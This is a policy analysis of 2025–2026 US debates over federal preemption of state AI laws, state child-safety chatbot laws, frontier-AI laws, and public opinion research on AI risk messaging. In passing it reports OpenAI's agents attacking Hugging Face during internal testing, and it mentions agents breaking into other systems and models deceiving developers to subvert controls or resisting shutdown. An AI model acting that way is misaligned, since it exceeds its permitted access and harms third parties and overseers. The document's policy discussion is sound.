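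Obernolte and Trahan had answered the argument for state law in a joint article, quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). They wrote that "risks created by AI don't stop at state lines" because companies build the most advanced systems in one state and people use them in all 50. This argument is stronger for frontier models than for most technologies, since a developer can't easily train one model for California and another for Texas. It supports a federal rule, but it does not show why states should be unable to add to that rule, and Steinhauser objected to restricting states in this way.

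Some companies opposed the draft too. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that many observers thought it unlikely to leave committee. The White House was sceptical of any plan with strict requirements for companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). That scepticism mattered because the White House was working that month on another trade that would have burdened frontier developers less.

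### The White House offer to Blackburn

Blackburn had helped to defeat the moratorium by leaving her deal with Cruz. In June 2026 she became the White House's partner in a new one. As Stan (2026) described it in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety*, Congress would block state AI regulation for three years and in return pass three things:

- KOSA, the children's online safety bill
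- the NO FAKES Act, which would create a federal right against unauthorised digital copies of a person's voice or likeness
- a federal requirement for age verification online

These were close to what Blackburn had said she wanted in 2025. In *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption*, Zweifel-Keegan sorts her AI priorities into children, creators, communities and the censorship of conservatives. Her office could claim to have covered the first three, but reports of the talks did not mention the fourth. She was also running for governor of Tennessee, and passing a federal law or winning Trump's endorsement would have helped her campaign.

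Blackburn's office ruled out "blanket preemption" of laws on AI or child safety, but that promise still allowed a federal law to displace many state laws. If child-safety laws were fully exempt, state chatbot laws would survive, but SB 53 probably would not. If the exemption carried a condition, as the 2025 one did, companies could challenge the chatbot laws too. Blackburn had no published text showing which kind of exemption would apply.

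The White House invited several conservative groups to discuss the plan, including the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, the American Principles Project and the Ethics and Public Policy Center, along with RAINN, a nonpartisan group that works against sexual violence. It met separately with companies, reportedly Apple, Google, Meta and xAI. Two of the conservative groups belonged to the Alliance for a Better Future, which opposed removing state protections. Attendees told reporters that the White House was eager for a package that could pass both chambers, but the administration would not say which children's bills it supported.

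The exchange had advantages for child-safety advocates, who would give up some state laws for three years and get federal laws that did not expire. KOSA had stalled in the House in 2024, so help from a Republican president might have been their best chance of passing it. But senators had first introduced KOSA in February 2022, nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Advocates would have given up some power over chatbots in return for rules written mainly for social media.

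The exchange was much worse for catastrophic-risk advocates. None of the three bills dealt with weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. If the deal had passed as reported, these advocates would have lost the state laws without gaining the federal rules that Obernolte and Trahan had offered a few days earlier. Three years is also a long time in AI development. In the three years before June 2026, AI went from chatbots that struggled with long tasks to agents that could break into other companies' systems.

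### The dispute over KOSA and age verification

The plan depended on child-safety bills that were themselves in dispute. The Senate's version of KOSA contains a duty of care, under which a platform designing a feature would have to take reasonable care to prevent certain foreseeable harms to minors, such as eating disorders, suicidal behaviour and compulsive use.

Free-speech groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, have long argued that this duty would lead to censorship. A platform can't predict which posts will make a particular teenager anxious or depressed, so its safest course is to hide whole subjects. It might remove advice on recovering from an eating disorder along with posts that encourage one. Campaigners also feared that officials would use their discretion over enforcement to target subjects they disliked, such as abortion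 or gender identity.

Blackburn and her Democratic co-sponsor, Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, reply that the duty covers features such as endless scrolling, not speech. Their bill lets minors search for whatever they want and bars the government from enforcing the duty based on a user's viewpoint. This is a good answer for searches but works less well for recommendations, because a recommendation system is a design feature whose purpose is to choose what people see.

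Age verification raises a different objection. A service can't identify children without also checking adults, who may have to upload an identity document or submit to a face scan. That makes anonymous speech harder and creates records that hackers can steal. Supporters can cite the Supreme Court's June 2025 decision upholding a Texas law that requires age checks on pornographic websites, but that case concerned material that states may keep from children. Most of what teenagers read on social media or in a chatbot's answers is speech they have a right to see.

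These objections also made the votes harder to predict. Rand Paul, for example, had reason to oppose both parts of a package that combined preemption with KOSA. He was one of the four Republicans who brought down the moratorium and one of the three senators who voted against KOSA in 2024.

House Republicans dealt with the free-speech problem by removing the duty of care and relying more on parental controls. Gus Bilirakis, the Florida Republican who sponsored the House version, argued that a law could not protect children if the courts struck it down. Fairplay, a children's advocacy group that had campaigned for the Senate bill, thought the House version required too little of the companies. Blumenthal called it "dead in the Senate", according to MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026).

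The House passed its package anyway on 29 June, by 267 votes to 117. The package left out the duty that senators considered essential, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*. On 5 August the Senate Commerce Committee responded by unanimously approving KOSA, as Hagen (2026) reports in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*. The committee advanced four measures in all, which also dealt with AI chatbots, and several senators called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

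Preemption was in dispute even within the children's package. Zweifel-Keegan lists it among the issues that divided Democrats and Republicans on the House committee, along with parental control and the privacy risks of age checks. A parents' group that accepted the White House's trade could therefore have seen states lose power twice, under the AI law and under the children's law offered in exchange. The more the children's bills advanced on their own, the less reason their supporters had to accept AI preemption to pass them.

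### The FRONTIER Act and state law

In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a shorter bill that contained only the rules on catastrophic risk and preempted less state law. Under Section 9(b), as quoted by Broadband Breakfast, states could not impose "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: transparency about risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. The *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office specifies that this means catastrophic risk from frontier models. It also lists the exemptions, including a new one for "laws protecting minors".

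The effect on any state law depends largely on the definition of catastrophic risk. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The model must also have helped with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user.

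If a state required companion chatbots to direct suicidal minors to a crisis line, a company would have almost no argument that the FRONTIER Act displaced that law. One child's death is far below the 50-death threshold for catastrophic risk, so the law would not address that kind of risk. It would also qualify for the exemption for minors.

SB 53 would be in a much weaker position. It requires large frontier developers to publish their plans for catastrophic risk and report safety incidents, which are two of the three areas the bill would bar states from regulating. Trahan's office names SB 53 as a target, along with New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. California could still argue that SB 53's duties were not "new" because the law was in force before Congress acted. The sponsors' summary supports the opposite reading, but a court would give more weight to the statute's text. SB 53's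 whistleblower protections would probably survive because they fall outside the three areas.

If Utah's failed bill had become law, the FRONTIER Act would have preempted its requirement that developers publish plans on catastrophic risk but left its duty to protect child users in place. Supporters of such bills had gained votes by combining the two subjects, and the Act would have separated them again.

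The table applies the sponsors' summaries of the June draft and the July bill to six kinds of state rule.

| State rule | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbots must send suicidal minors to a crisis line | Survives as a rule on deployment | Survives |
| Developers must train models to avoid harming minors | At risk for three years | Survives as a law protecting minors |
| Developers must publish plans for catastrophic risk, as in SB 53 | Probably suspended for three years | Barred |
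| Developers must have outside audits for catastrophic risk, as in SB 315 | Probably suspended for three years | Barred |
| Developers must take reasonable care to prevent catastrophe, as in SB 1047 | Suspended at least for training | Outside the three areas, but open to challenge |
| No business may deceive consumers | Survives | Survives |

Because of its exemption for minors, the July bill would let a state tell developers to change how they train a model if the purpose was to protect children, but the state could not require them to publish their plans for preventing a biological attack. Surprisingly, the bill's wording also appears to leave room for a reasonable-care law like SB 1047, which was stricter than SB 53, because a duty of care is not a duty of disclosure, auditing or reporting. A developer would argue that such a law obstructed the federal scheme, and a court might agree.

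What the bill offered in return was stronger than the June draft. Frontier models are those whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations, and the duties grow with the size of the developer:

| Developer | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a frontier model | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents |
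| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a risk plan, with a yearly outside audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Hire a licensed organisation to assess whether the safeguards are adequate |

*The revenue and spending figures cover the previous 36 months. Each group also has the duties of those above it in the table.*

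The most demanding assessments apply only to developers that meet both financial tests, so one that had spent $12 billion on AI but earned only $4 billion would be exempt, however capable its models were.

The FRONTIER Act would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order could last up to 45 days and a final order 90 days, and the secretary could renew a final order after a new finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day. This suspension power went further than SB 1047, which left release decisions to developers.

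Catastrophic-risk advocates still had reasons for caution. The bill defines "acceptable" safeguards as those that leave a model's expected benefits greater than its catastrophic risk, so an assessor who expected enormous benefits could accept a large risk. The organisations that make these assessments would be immune from most lawsuits after a disaster, which might encourage careful firms to enter the business but would also remove one penalty for careless work. The secretary would be allowed, but not required, to suspend a model. Howard Lutnick, who held the office in 2025, had lobbied for the moratorium. If a secretary with his views chose not to act, the states could not use their own audits instead.

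State attorneys general would keep a role in enforcement. They could choose to receive incident reports and could seek the federal penalties, which reach $1 million per violation per day for breaking the transparency and assessment rules. The reports might help an office that now has to rely on the company it is suing for information about lost agents.

In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, a release from his office, Rep. Jay Obernolte defended the FRONTIER Act as a way to "protect Americans from catastrophic risk" and give developers clear rules. His office added that a uniform standard would prevent a patchwork of state regulation. As of September, the bill was still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*.

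### The Senate talks

Senate negotiators were meanwhile discussing a stricter bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a September Reuters report based on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person who knew about the talks. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. The bill would override state AI laws.

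The phrase "duty of care" had moved from the debate over children's use of social media to the debate over catastrophic risks from AI. Both duties make a company responsible for foreseeable harm without specifying every precaution. But the AI duty would apply to harms that no model had yet caused, and the government could act before a model was released.

The negotiators were John Thune, the majority leader, Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and Ted Cruz. Fifteen months earlier, Cruz had tried to make states stop enforcing their AI laws in return for broadband money. Now he wrote that he was working on catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. He still wanted to preempt state law, so the shift probably owed more to events and the need for 60 votes than to a change of philosophy. He had also cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted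 to focus on child safety.

No bill text was public, so the effect on state laws is uncertain. Lawmakers would have had little reason to preempt companion-chatbot laws in a bill limited to catastrophic risk, but the report did not describe an exemption for them. State laws on frontier models were the most obvious target for preemption. Catastrophic-risk advocates would have had to decide whether a federal power to block models was worth losing those laws, which would have depended on who tested the models. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models, and this was the main point of disagreement.

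Maria Cantwell, who had fought the moratorium as the committee's senior Democrat, publicly raised concerns about the talks in September (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). The talks had stopped by the end of the month. Cruz said "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill" and that the committee could act only after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

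### The federal position in December 2026

Congress has passed no law that generally preempts state AI laws. The administration's executive order, its recommendations to Congress and the commission's proposed statement are not statutes. Broadband Breakfast reported on 29 November that it was still unclear whether the task force or the commission's theory would produce a court ruling before Congress legislated. SB 53 therefore remains enforceable, as do the states' laws on children and chatbots unless a court blocks them for some other reason.

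The House and Senate children's bills still differ over the duty of care. After a Senate committee approved KOSA in August, the bill needed a vote of the full Senate and then an agreement with the House. Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to start again in the next one.

*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) says that Democrats will control both chambers from January and predicts that the elections could bring a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws. Trahan has already changed her offer. On 19 November she published a new outline of the FRONTIER Act that calls for "floor preemption", under which state laws that protect people more than the federal act would remain in force and weaker ones would be overridden.

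A floor would meet Steinhauser's main objection, but someone would have to decide which law was more protective. SB 53 places its heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, regardless of how much they spend. A company with $600 million in annual revenue that had spent $300 million on AI over three years would have to publish a risk plan under California's law but not under the July version of the federal bill. A company with $100 million in revenue that had spent $2 billion on AI would have to publish one only under the federal bill. Neither law is stricter for every company, so a court might have to compare them duty by duty.

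Developers that want a single national rule would gain much less from a floor than from the original bill, because California could still go further. Trump can veto whatever Congress passes, so a Democratic majority that insists on a floor will need either his signature or enough Republican votes to reach the two thirds of both chambers required to override him.

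## What child-safety and frontier-AI laws require

State laws are the main American rules written for chatbots and frontier models. Some protect children who talk to chatbots, and others address catastrophic risk from the most capable models. Several large companies must obey both kinds because California's definition of a companion chatbot also covers general assistants such as ChatGPT.

### Chatbot laws for children

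Governor Newsom signed SB 243, by the Democratic state senator Steve Padilla, on 13 October 2025. CalMatters (2025) described it as among the first American laws on chatbots. Operators must have a protocol for responding to suicidal users, including referral to a crisis line, and must disclose that a chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might think it was human. When they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) explains that injured users can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

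Common Sense Media and Tech Oversight California withdrew their support for SB 243 over what they called "industry-friendly exemptions", according to ArcaMax. Common Sense Media was sponsoring a stricter bill, AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. It would have barred companies from offering minors any companion chatbot foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or violence, or of having sexually explicit exchanges with them. The Assembly passed an earlier version 59 to 12, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 1064* (2025). Nearly 70 organisations backed the final bill, according to Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbot Bill on Gov. Newsom’s Desk Receives New Wave of Support* (2025).

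The word "capable" made AB 1064 hard to obey. A persistent user can get a language model to write almost anything, so a company could be sure of complying only by excluding minors. Newsom vetoed the bill on that ground in October 2025, warning that it could "unintentionally lead to a total ban". He had vetoed SB 1047 a year earlier, but bereaved parents had not campaigned for that bill. AB 1064 was about children's deaths, and its child-safety framing still did not protect it once it threatened to take a popular product off the market.

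Newsom promised to work on a replacement. On 10 September 2026 he signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, along with 12 other bills on children's online safety. Adam's Law had passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children* from Senator Steve Padilla's office.

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires reasonable measures to prevent harmful answers, but a chatbot doesn't have to be incapable of giving them. A chatbot should not encourage a child to self-harm, express romantic interest, claim to be conscious or flatter the child excessively. Unless a parent changes the settings, a child can chat for up to one hour at a time and two hours a day, without push notifications or memory that carries over between conversations. Information needed to keep the child safe doesn't count as memory, so OpenAI could probably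 keep using its temporary notes about warning signs.

*California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. But under the law's text, when a threat is credible and imminent, an operator can notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or offer the child a direct connection to a crisis line.

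Most of these duties begin on 1 July 2027. The act also deletes SB 243's duties toward known minors, and the amended section does not delay the deletion. If the deletion takes effect in January, as California laws normally do, then for the six months before the new rules begin, companies would have no duty under SB 243 to remind minors to take breaks.

ABC News reported in June 2026 that other states, some led by Republicans and some by Democrats, are also restricting how chatbots interact with children. New York's legislature passed a bill that builds on AB 1064's language. Two California groups, Parent Collective and the Children's Advocacy Institute, preferred that bill to SB 1119 and wanted California to prohibit simulated intimacy, affection and friendship. SB 1119 restricts romance and emotional dependence but doesn't prohibit chatbots from acting as friends.

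Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. As introduced, it would ban AI companions for minors, make chatbot companies verify every user's age, and require regular reminders that a chatbot is not human. It would also create criminal fines of up to $100,000 for companies whose chatbots solicit sexual conduct from minors or encourage suicide. Newsom's objection to AB 1064 applies even more strongly to the GUARD Act, since its stated purpose is to ban companions for minors.

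### Frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois

The working group that Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 reported in June 2025. It recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, and Scott Wiener's SB 53 put those recommendations into law. The newsletter article *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* calls the bill SB 1047's "weaker sequel". Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025.

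California's SB 53 places several main duties on developers, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025). They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, publish a report before releasing a new frontier model, send risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services and report critical safety incidents. The assessments cover models that a company uses only internally. The law also protects employees who report dangers, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

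Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 does not require developers to take reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe, build in a full shutdown or withhold a dangerous model. The legislature acknowledged this gap in its findings, writing that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care" (quoted in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). The maximum penalty is $1 million, according to BillTrack50, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold where the heaviest duties begin, and a much smaller share for OpenAI or Google.

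Encode and Economic Security California Action, which had both sponsored SB 1047, also sponsored SB 53, along with the Secure AI Project. None of the three is a parents' or family organisation. The Senate approved SB 53 by 29 votes to 8 and the Assembly by 45 to 7, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. These margins were narrower than SB 1119's a year later.

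New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, by 119 to 22 in the Assembly and 58 to 1 in the Senate. That version prohibited releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" and allowed fines of $10 million, or $30 million for later violations. Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, then proposed replacing almost all of it with a version of California's law.

In December 2025 The Verge reported that more than 150 parents, supported by ParentsTogether Action and the Tech Oversight Project, had asked Hochul to sign the bill without changes. Some parents had lost children to harms they blamed on chatbots or social media.

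Hochul signed the act on 19 December, after legislators agreed to amend it. The parents may have helped to secure her signature, but they did not save the strongest parts of the bill. The amendments removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Legislators kept some provisions that are stricter than California's. Developers must describe their safety measures "in detail" and report most critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee developers.

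Illinois's SB 315 follows the California and New York laws and adds an outside auditor, who checks whether a developer is following its own policies. The bill drew nearly unanimous support, according to ABC News, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | Enforcement and penalties | In force |
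|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Suicide protocol, AI notices, yearly reports to the state | Injured users can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation | January 2026; reports from July 2027 |
| California SB 1119 | Operators of companion chatbots, with most duties only for those that admit minors | Risk assessment before release, audits, time limits, parental controls | Suits by public prosecutors and by children who suffer actual harm | Mostly July 2027 |
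| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with the heaviest duties above $500 million in revenue | Risk plan, model reports, incident reports, whistleblower protection | State attorney general; up to $1 million | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Detailed risk plan, model reports, incident reports within 72 hours | State attorney general; up to $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
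| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Risk plan and yearly outside audit | Auditor reviews compliance with the developer's own policies | January 2027; audits from 2028 |

New York counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Deception by a model counts only if the model uses it to subvert its developer's controls in a way that increases catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is not known to have injured anyone, so OpenAI might not have to report a similar attack under this definition unless the agents had deceived the company in that way.

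### Safety audits and the California ballot measures

Audits are the clearest test of whether a child-safety law can also help with catastrophic risk. The original AB 1064 would have required developers to put their AI models through a safety audit, according to Transformer. The California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) records that the Senate removed "several provisions and covered applications that raised opposition concerns" and limited the bill to companion chatbots. Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media preferred the original to the "watered-down" version that reached Newsom.

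SB 243 lost an audit requirement in the same session. The trade group TechNet told the Assembly committee that legislators had removed it after companies explained its costs and the risk of exposing confidential information. In 2025, both children's bills lost their audit requirements, the provision most useful to catastrophic-risk advocates, and kept their bans and notices.

A week after the veto, Common Sense Media tried to bypass the governor by filing a ballot measure that reused much of AB 1064's language, according to MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*. OpenAI proposed a rival measure that largely repeated existing law. Under the terms of both measures, the one with more votes would prevail (CalMatters, 2026), so OpenAI could have defeated the stricter proposal by outpolling it.

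On 9 January 2026 the two organisations merged their measures into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, which Common Sense Media (2026) called the most comprehensive effort of its kind in the country. The act would have required age checks and parental controls and restricted emotional manipulation and advertising. It also brought back independent safety audits, as Government Technology's *Statewide AI Safety Measure Emerges for California Youth* reports.

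Many of Common Sense Media's usual allies objected. EPIC (2026) joined child-safety and technology groups in asking OpenAI to withdraw the measure. They argued that its protections were too narrow, that it limited families' ability to sue, and that companies should not write the rules for harms they were accused of causing. Children Now, a California advocacy group, complained of "numerous loopholes". By then at least seven families were suing OpenAI over suicides or psychiatric hospitalisations, so the company clearly stood to benefit from limits on lawsuits.

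Common Sense Media and OpenAI put the measure on hold, and it never reached the voters. On 26 March, Common Sense Media endorsed the legislators' new bill in its *Statement on New Legislation in California to Protect Kids* (2026). The Assembly committee wrote that SB 1119 built on the measure's framework, including its audits.

The threat of a ballot measure may also have made the industry more willing to negotiate. In the California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), a business coalition opposed the bill unless amended but called it "an important step in the right direction". It contrasted the legislature, where everyone had "a seat at the table", with the ballot proposals. The coalition still called audits burdensome and ineffective.

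In a letter to Newsom, *Senate Bill 1119* (2026), OpenAI named independent audits among the provisions it supported and cited its earlier work on the ballot measure. This is a gain for people who want outside scrutiny of frontier developers, two years after OpenAI opposed SB 1047. But the audits cover only compliance with a children's safety law.

Legislators also weakened the audits before the bill passed. The June draft required operators to send every audit report to the attorney general. Padilla's office still described the final bill that way, but according to the legislature's digest, the enacted text gives the attorney general a copy only on request and "for cause". This makes the attorney general less likely to learn of a problem that nobody suspected.

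Illinois enacted a requirement for catastrophic-risk audits in July, before Newsom signed California's children's law, SB 1119. Illinois legislators used California's and New York's frontier laws as models, so SB 1119 cannot have set the precedent for the Illinois requirement.

### Utah's combined bill

Doug Fiefia's HB 286 covered both child safety and frontier AI. It would have required large frontier developers to publish a child-safety plan, explain how they were reducing cybersecurity risks and protect whistleblowers, according to MacKenzie's *White House Pressures Utah to Drop Kids AI Safety Bill*. The whistleblower clause could have helped with both kinds of harm, because an employee may be the only person able to report that a company ignored a warning.

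Trump's December 2025 executive order told his advisers not to propose overriding state child-safety laws. But in early 2026 the White House sent Utah's legislature a memo that called HB 286 "unfixable" and said the administration was "categorically opposed" to it. The bill later died in the state Senate.

Brad Carson, whose group Americans for Responsible Innovation published MacKenzie's account, took the memo as proof that the administration's promises about children were "lip service". But the administration also wanted to stop states from regulating frontier developers, and it is at least as likely that it opposed HB 286 for doing so, regardless of what the bill did for children. The memo gave no legal reason, so we can't tell from it which part of the bill the administration objected to.

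On either reading, adding child safety did not protect the other duties. It may have kept Utah from passing a children's law that the White House would not have opposed, though nobody introduced the child-safety plan as a separate bill to test this. Catastrophic-risk advocates who propose a combined bill are therefore asking their allies to accept a greater risk of getting nothing.

### Which child-safety duties reach catastrophic risk

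The most promising overlap is testing before release. SB 1119 requires operators to assess the risks of a new or substantially changed chatbot before offering it to the public, explain their methods and reduce the dangers they find. Complying requires staff who can test a model and delay its release, and the same staff could test for other dangers. Rules against flattery may also encourage research on models that tell people what they want to hear.

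But the act only requires them to look for harm to children. Companies may reuse an assessment done for another law only if it has a substantially similar scope and effect, which a catastrophic-risk assessment would rarely have.

SB 1119 also applies too late to address some dangers. It applies when a company makes a chatbot available to users, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's own testing. SB 53 at least requires developers to summarize for the state the risks they find in internal use.

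An operator can avoid SB 1119's assessments and audits by excluding minors, since most of the bill's duties apply only to services that admit them. A costly audit gives companies a reason to do so. Excluding minors may be a success for child safety, but it doesn't make the model safer for adults or for people who never use it.

Audits are most useful when they examine whether safeguards work. SB 1119's auditors will check a company's controls against a detailed list written by legislators, while Illinois's will check whether a developer has followed its own policies. California's standard is therefore stricter, but Illinois's audit covers the dangers that worry catastrophic-risk advocates. Experience with either could help create a profession of AI auditors. Accountants already want part of that work, and the California Society of Certified Public Accountants told legislators that AI audits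 fell within its members' existing field. An accountant may be well qualified to check that a company kept its records properly but unable to tell whether a model would resist a shutdown.

Incident reports can also help if they reach someone who can act. Under SB 1119, an operator must let outsiders report child-safety incidents to it and must keep, for at least three years, records of conversations that indicate serious self-harm. These records could help parents and prosecutors reconstruct what happened to a child. Under the frontier laws, reports go to the state, which could notice the same failure at several companies, but the laws' definitions of an incident leave out many dangerous events that injure nobody.

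Whistleblower protection needs less technical adaptation than the other duties because an employee can report a hidden test result whether it concerns suicide or a cyberattack. SB 53 includes this protection and Utah's bill would have added it, but the official digest of SB 1119 does not mention it.

Age checks, time limits, parental controls and notices would do almost nothing to reduce the risks that frontier-AI laws address. Telling users that a chatbot is AI would not stop someone planning a biological attack, and a two-hour limit for minors would not slow an adult or an autonomous agent. These rules may still be worthwhile for children. They are also easier to explain to voters, and often cheaper for companies, than rules that let outsiders examine a model.

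The frontier laws do just as little to protect an individual child. Their thresholds for catastrophic risk are as high as the FRONTIER Act's, so a developer could comply with its risk plan while its chatbot encouraged a teenager's suicide. Either kind of law covers the other's main harm only if legislators write both harms into the text, as Fiefia did.

Some organisations now work on both child safety and frontier AI. Encode, which had sponsored SB 53, supported SB 1119 in April 2026, when the Children's Advocacy Institute still opposed it, according to the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). By July, Encode was asking for a stronger bill, and the institute was offering to support the bill if it was amended. Americans for Responsible Innovation has since created a state-level team to work on frontier risks and threats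 to workers and families, according to Route Fifty's *AI safety advocacy group launches new state-level effort*.

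## Polls, experiments and the 2026 elections

Groups that work on both child safety and frontier AI have to decide which to talk about first. Several experiments suggest that opening with extinction works worst with the general public. Polls and the 2026 elections provide less certain evidence of how many votes any of these concerns can change.

### Experiments with messages about AI

Social Change Lab, a British nonprofit that studies protest movements, reported the most relevant trial in March 2026. The preregistered, randomised study measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act on different harms from AI after reading about them. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to human relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. By the end, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

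The top score on the index is exactly 100, which suggests that the researchers scaled the other results against the best performer. If so, extinction's score of 14 means that it did about a seventh as well as the environment, not that 14% of readers would act on it. Each score also depends partly on how well the researchers wrote the passage about that harm.

The trial did not test a message about children and AI companions, a major subject of campaigning in 2025, and the modest score for relationships can't show how one would have done. There was a hint that it might have done well, as more participants wrote about their anger over child safety in the week when the scandal over fake nude images from xAI's chatbot Grok drew the most attention. This also means that the ranking could shift with the news.

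Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, though this is only a correlation. People were also readier to act on harms that were already happening, and on behalf of others they felt responsible for. The link with anger fits the history of the chatbot campaigns. Someone who read Meta's rules on "romantic or sensual" chats with children knew which company to be angry with, while people warned that everyone might die usually aren't told who is to blame.

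*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach et al., 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and also found that those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children did best. The two studies' results match on extinction but less clearly on jobs, which came well behind the environment in the British trial. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect extinction to their own lives. These explanations are plausible, but a test of which message works best can't establish why it works. Trippenbach and colleagues also work for campaign and communications organisations, which have a professional interest in the answer.

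Another experiment helps to explain why Megan Garcia and Matthew Raine were effective witnesses. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, researchers had 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read one of several stories about harm from AI, and measured their concern before and after. Every story raised concern, but stories about identifiable victims raised it significantly more than statistical ones. Readers found the individual stories more vivid, and in the researchers' analysis this vividness accounted for the difference. Advocates concerned with catastrophic risk could also tell stories about individuals, but they would have to invent the victims.

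Another criticism of extinction warnings is that they distract people from harms AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Exposure to stories about existential risk made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about current harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, accepts this as evidence against distraction in individuals, but notes that the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention remains an open question.

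Advocates who lead with child safety need to know whether a campaign about chatbots makes people more or less willing to support rules on catastrophic risk. The finding that talk of extinction doesn't distract people from present harms can't answer this, because it concerns the opposite effect.

Testing messages on the public does not show what persuades politicians. ControlAI, a small British campaign, won the support of more than 100 parliamentarians from different parties for AI safety measures by talking about extinction. A legislator in a private meeting has time to ask questions and may feel responsible for national security. A message that fails on a leaflet may therefore work in a meeting.

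### What polls measure

In an October 2025 Gallup poll, 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Support that high must cross party lines. Republicans and people who lean Republican make up more than two fifths of American adults, so even if everyone else agreed, about half of this group must have too.

Gallup's question also shows how wording can produce a lopsided result. It joined AI safety to data security, so someone who worried only about stolen passwords had a reason to say yes. The only drawback it mentioned was slower development, which few people would expect to notice. It left out whether Congress or the states should write the rules, so supporters and opponents of preemption could both cite the result. The neutrally worded 2024 poll on SB 1047 found a narrower margin, 62 to 25 in favour.

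People can agree that AI is dangerous when a pollster raises the subject but rarely think of catastrophic risk from AI unprompted. Rethink Priorities' *British public perception of existential risks* (2024) asked British adults to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, without suggesting any answers. Only 9% named AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, and 37% for pandemics. AI's share may be higher now, because the survey came before AI agents began breaking into other companies' systems.

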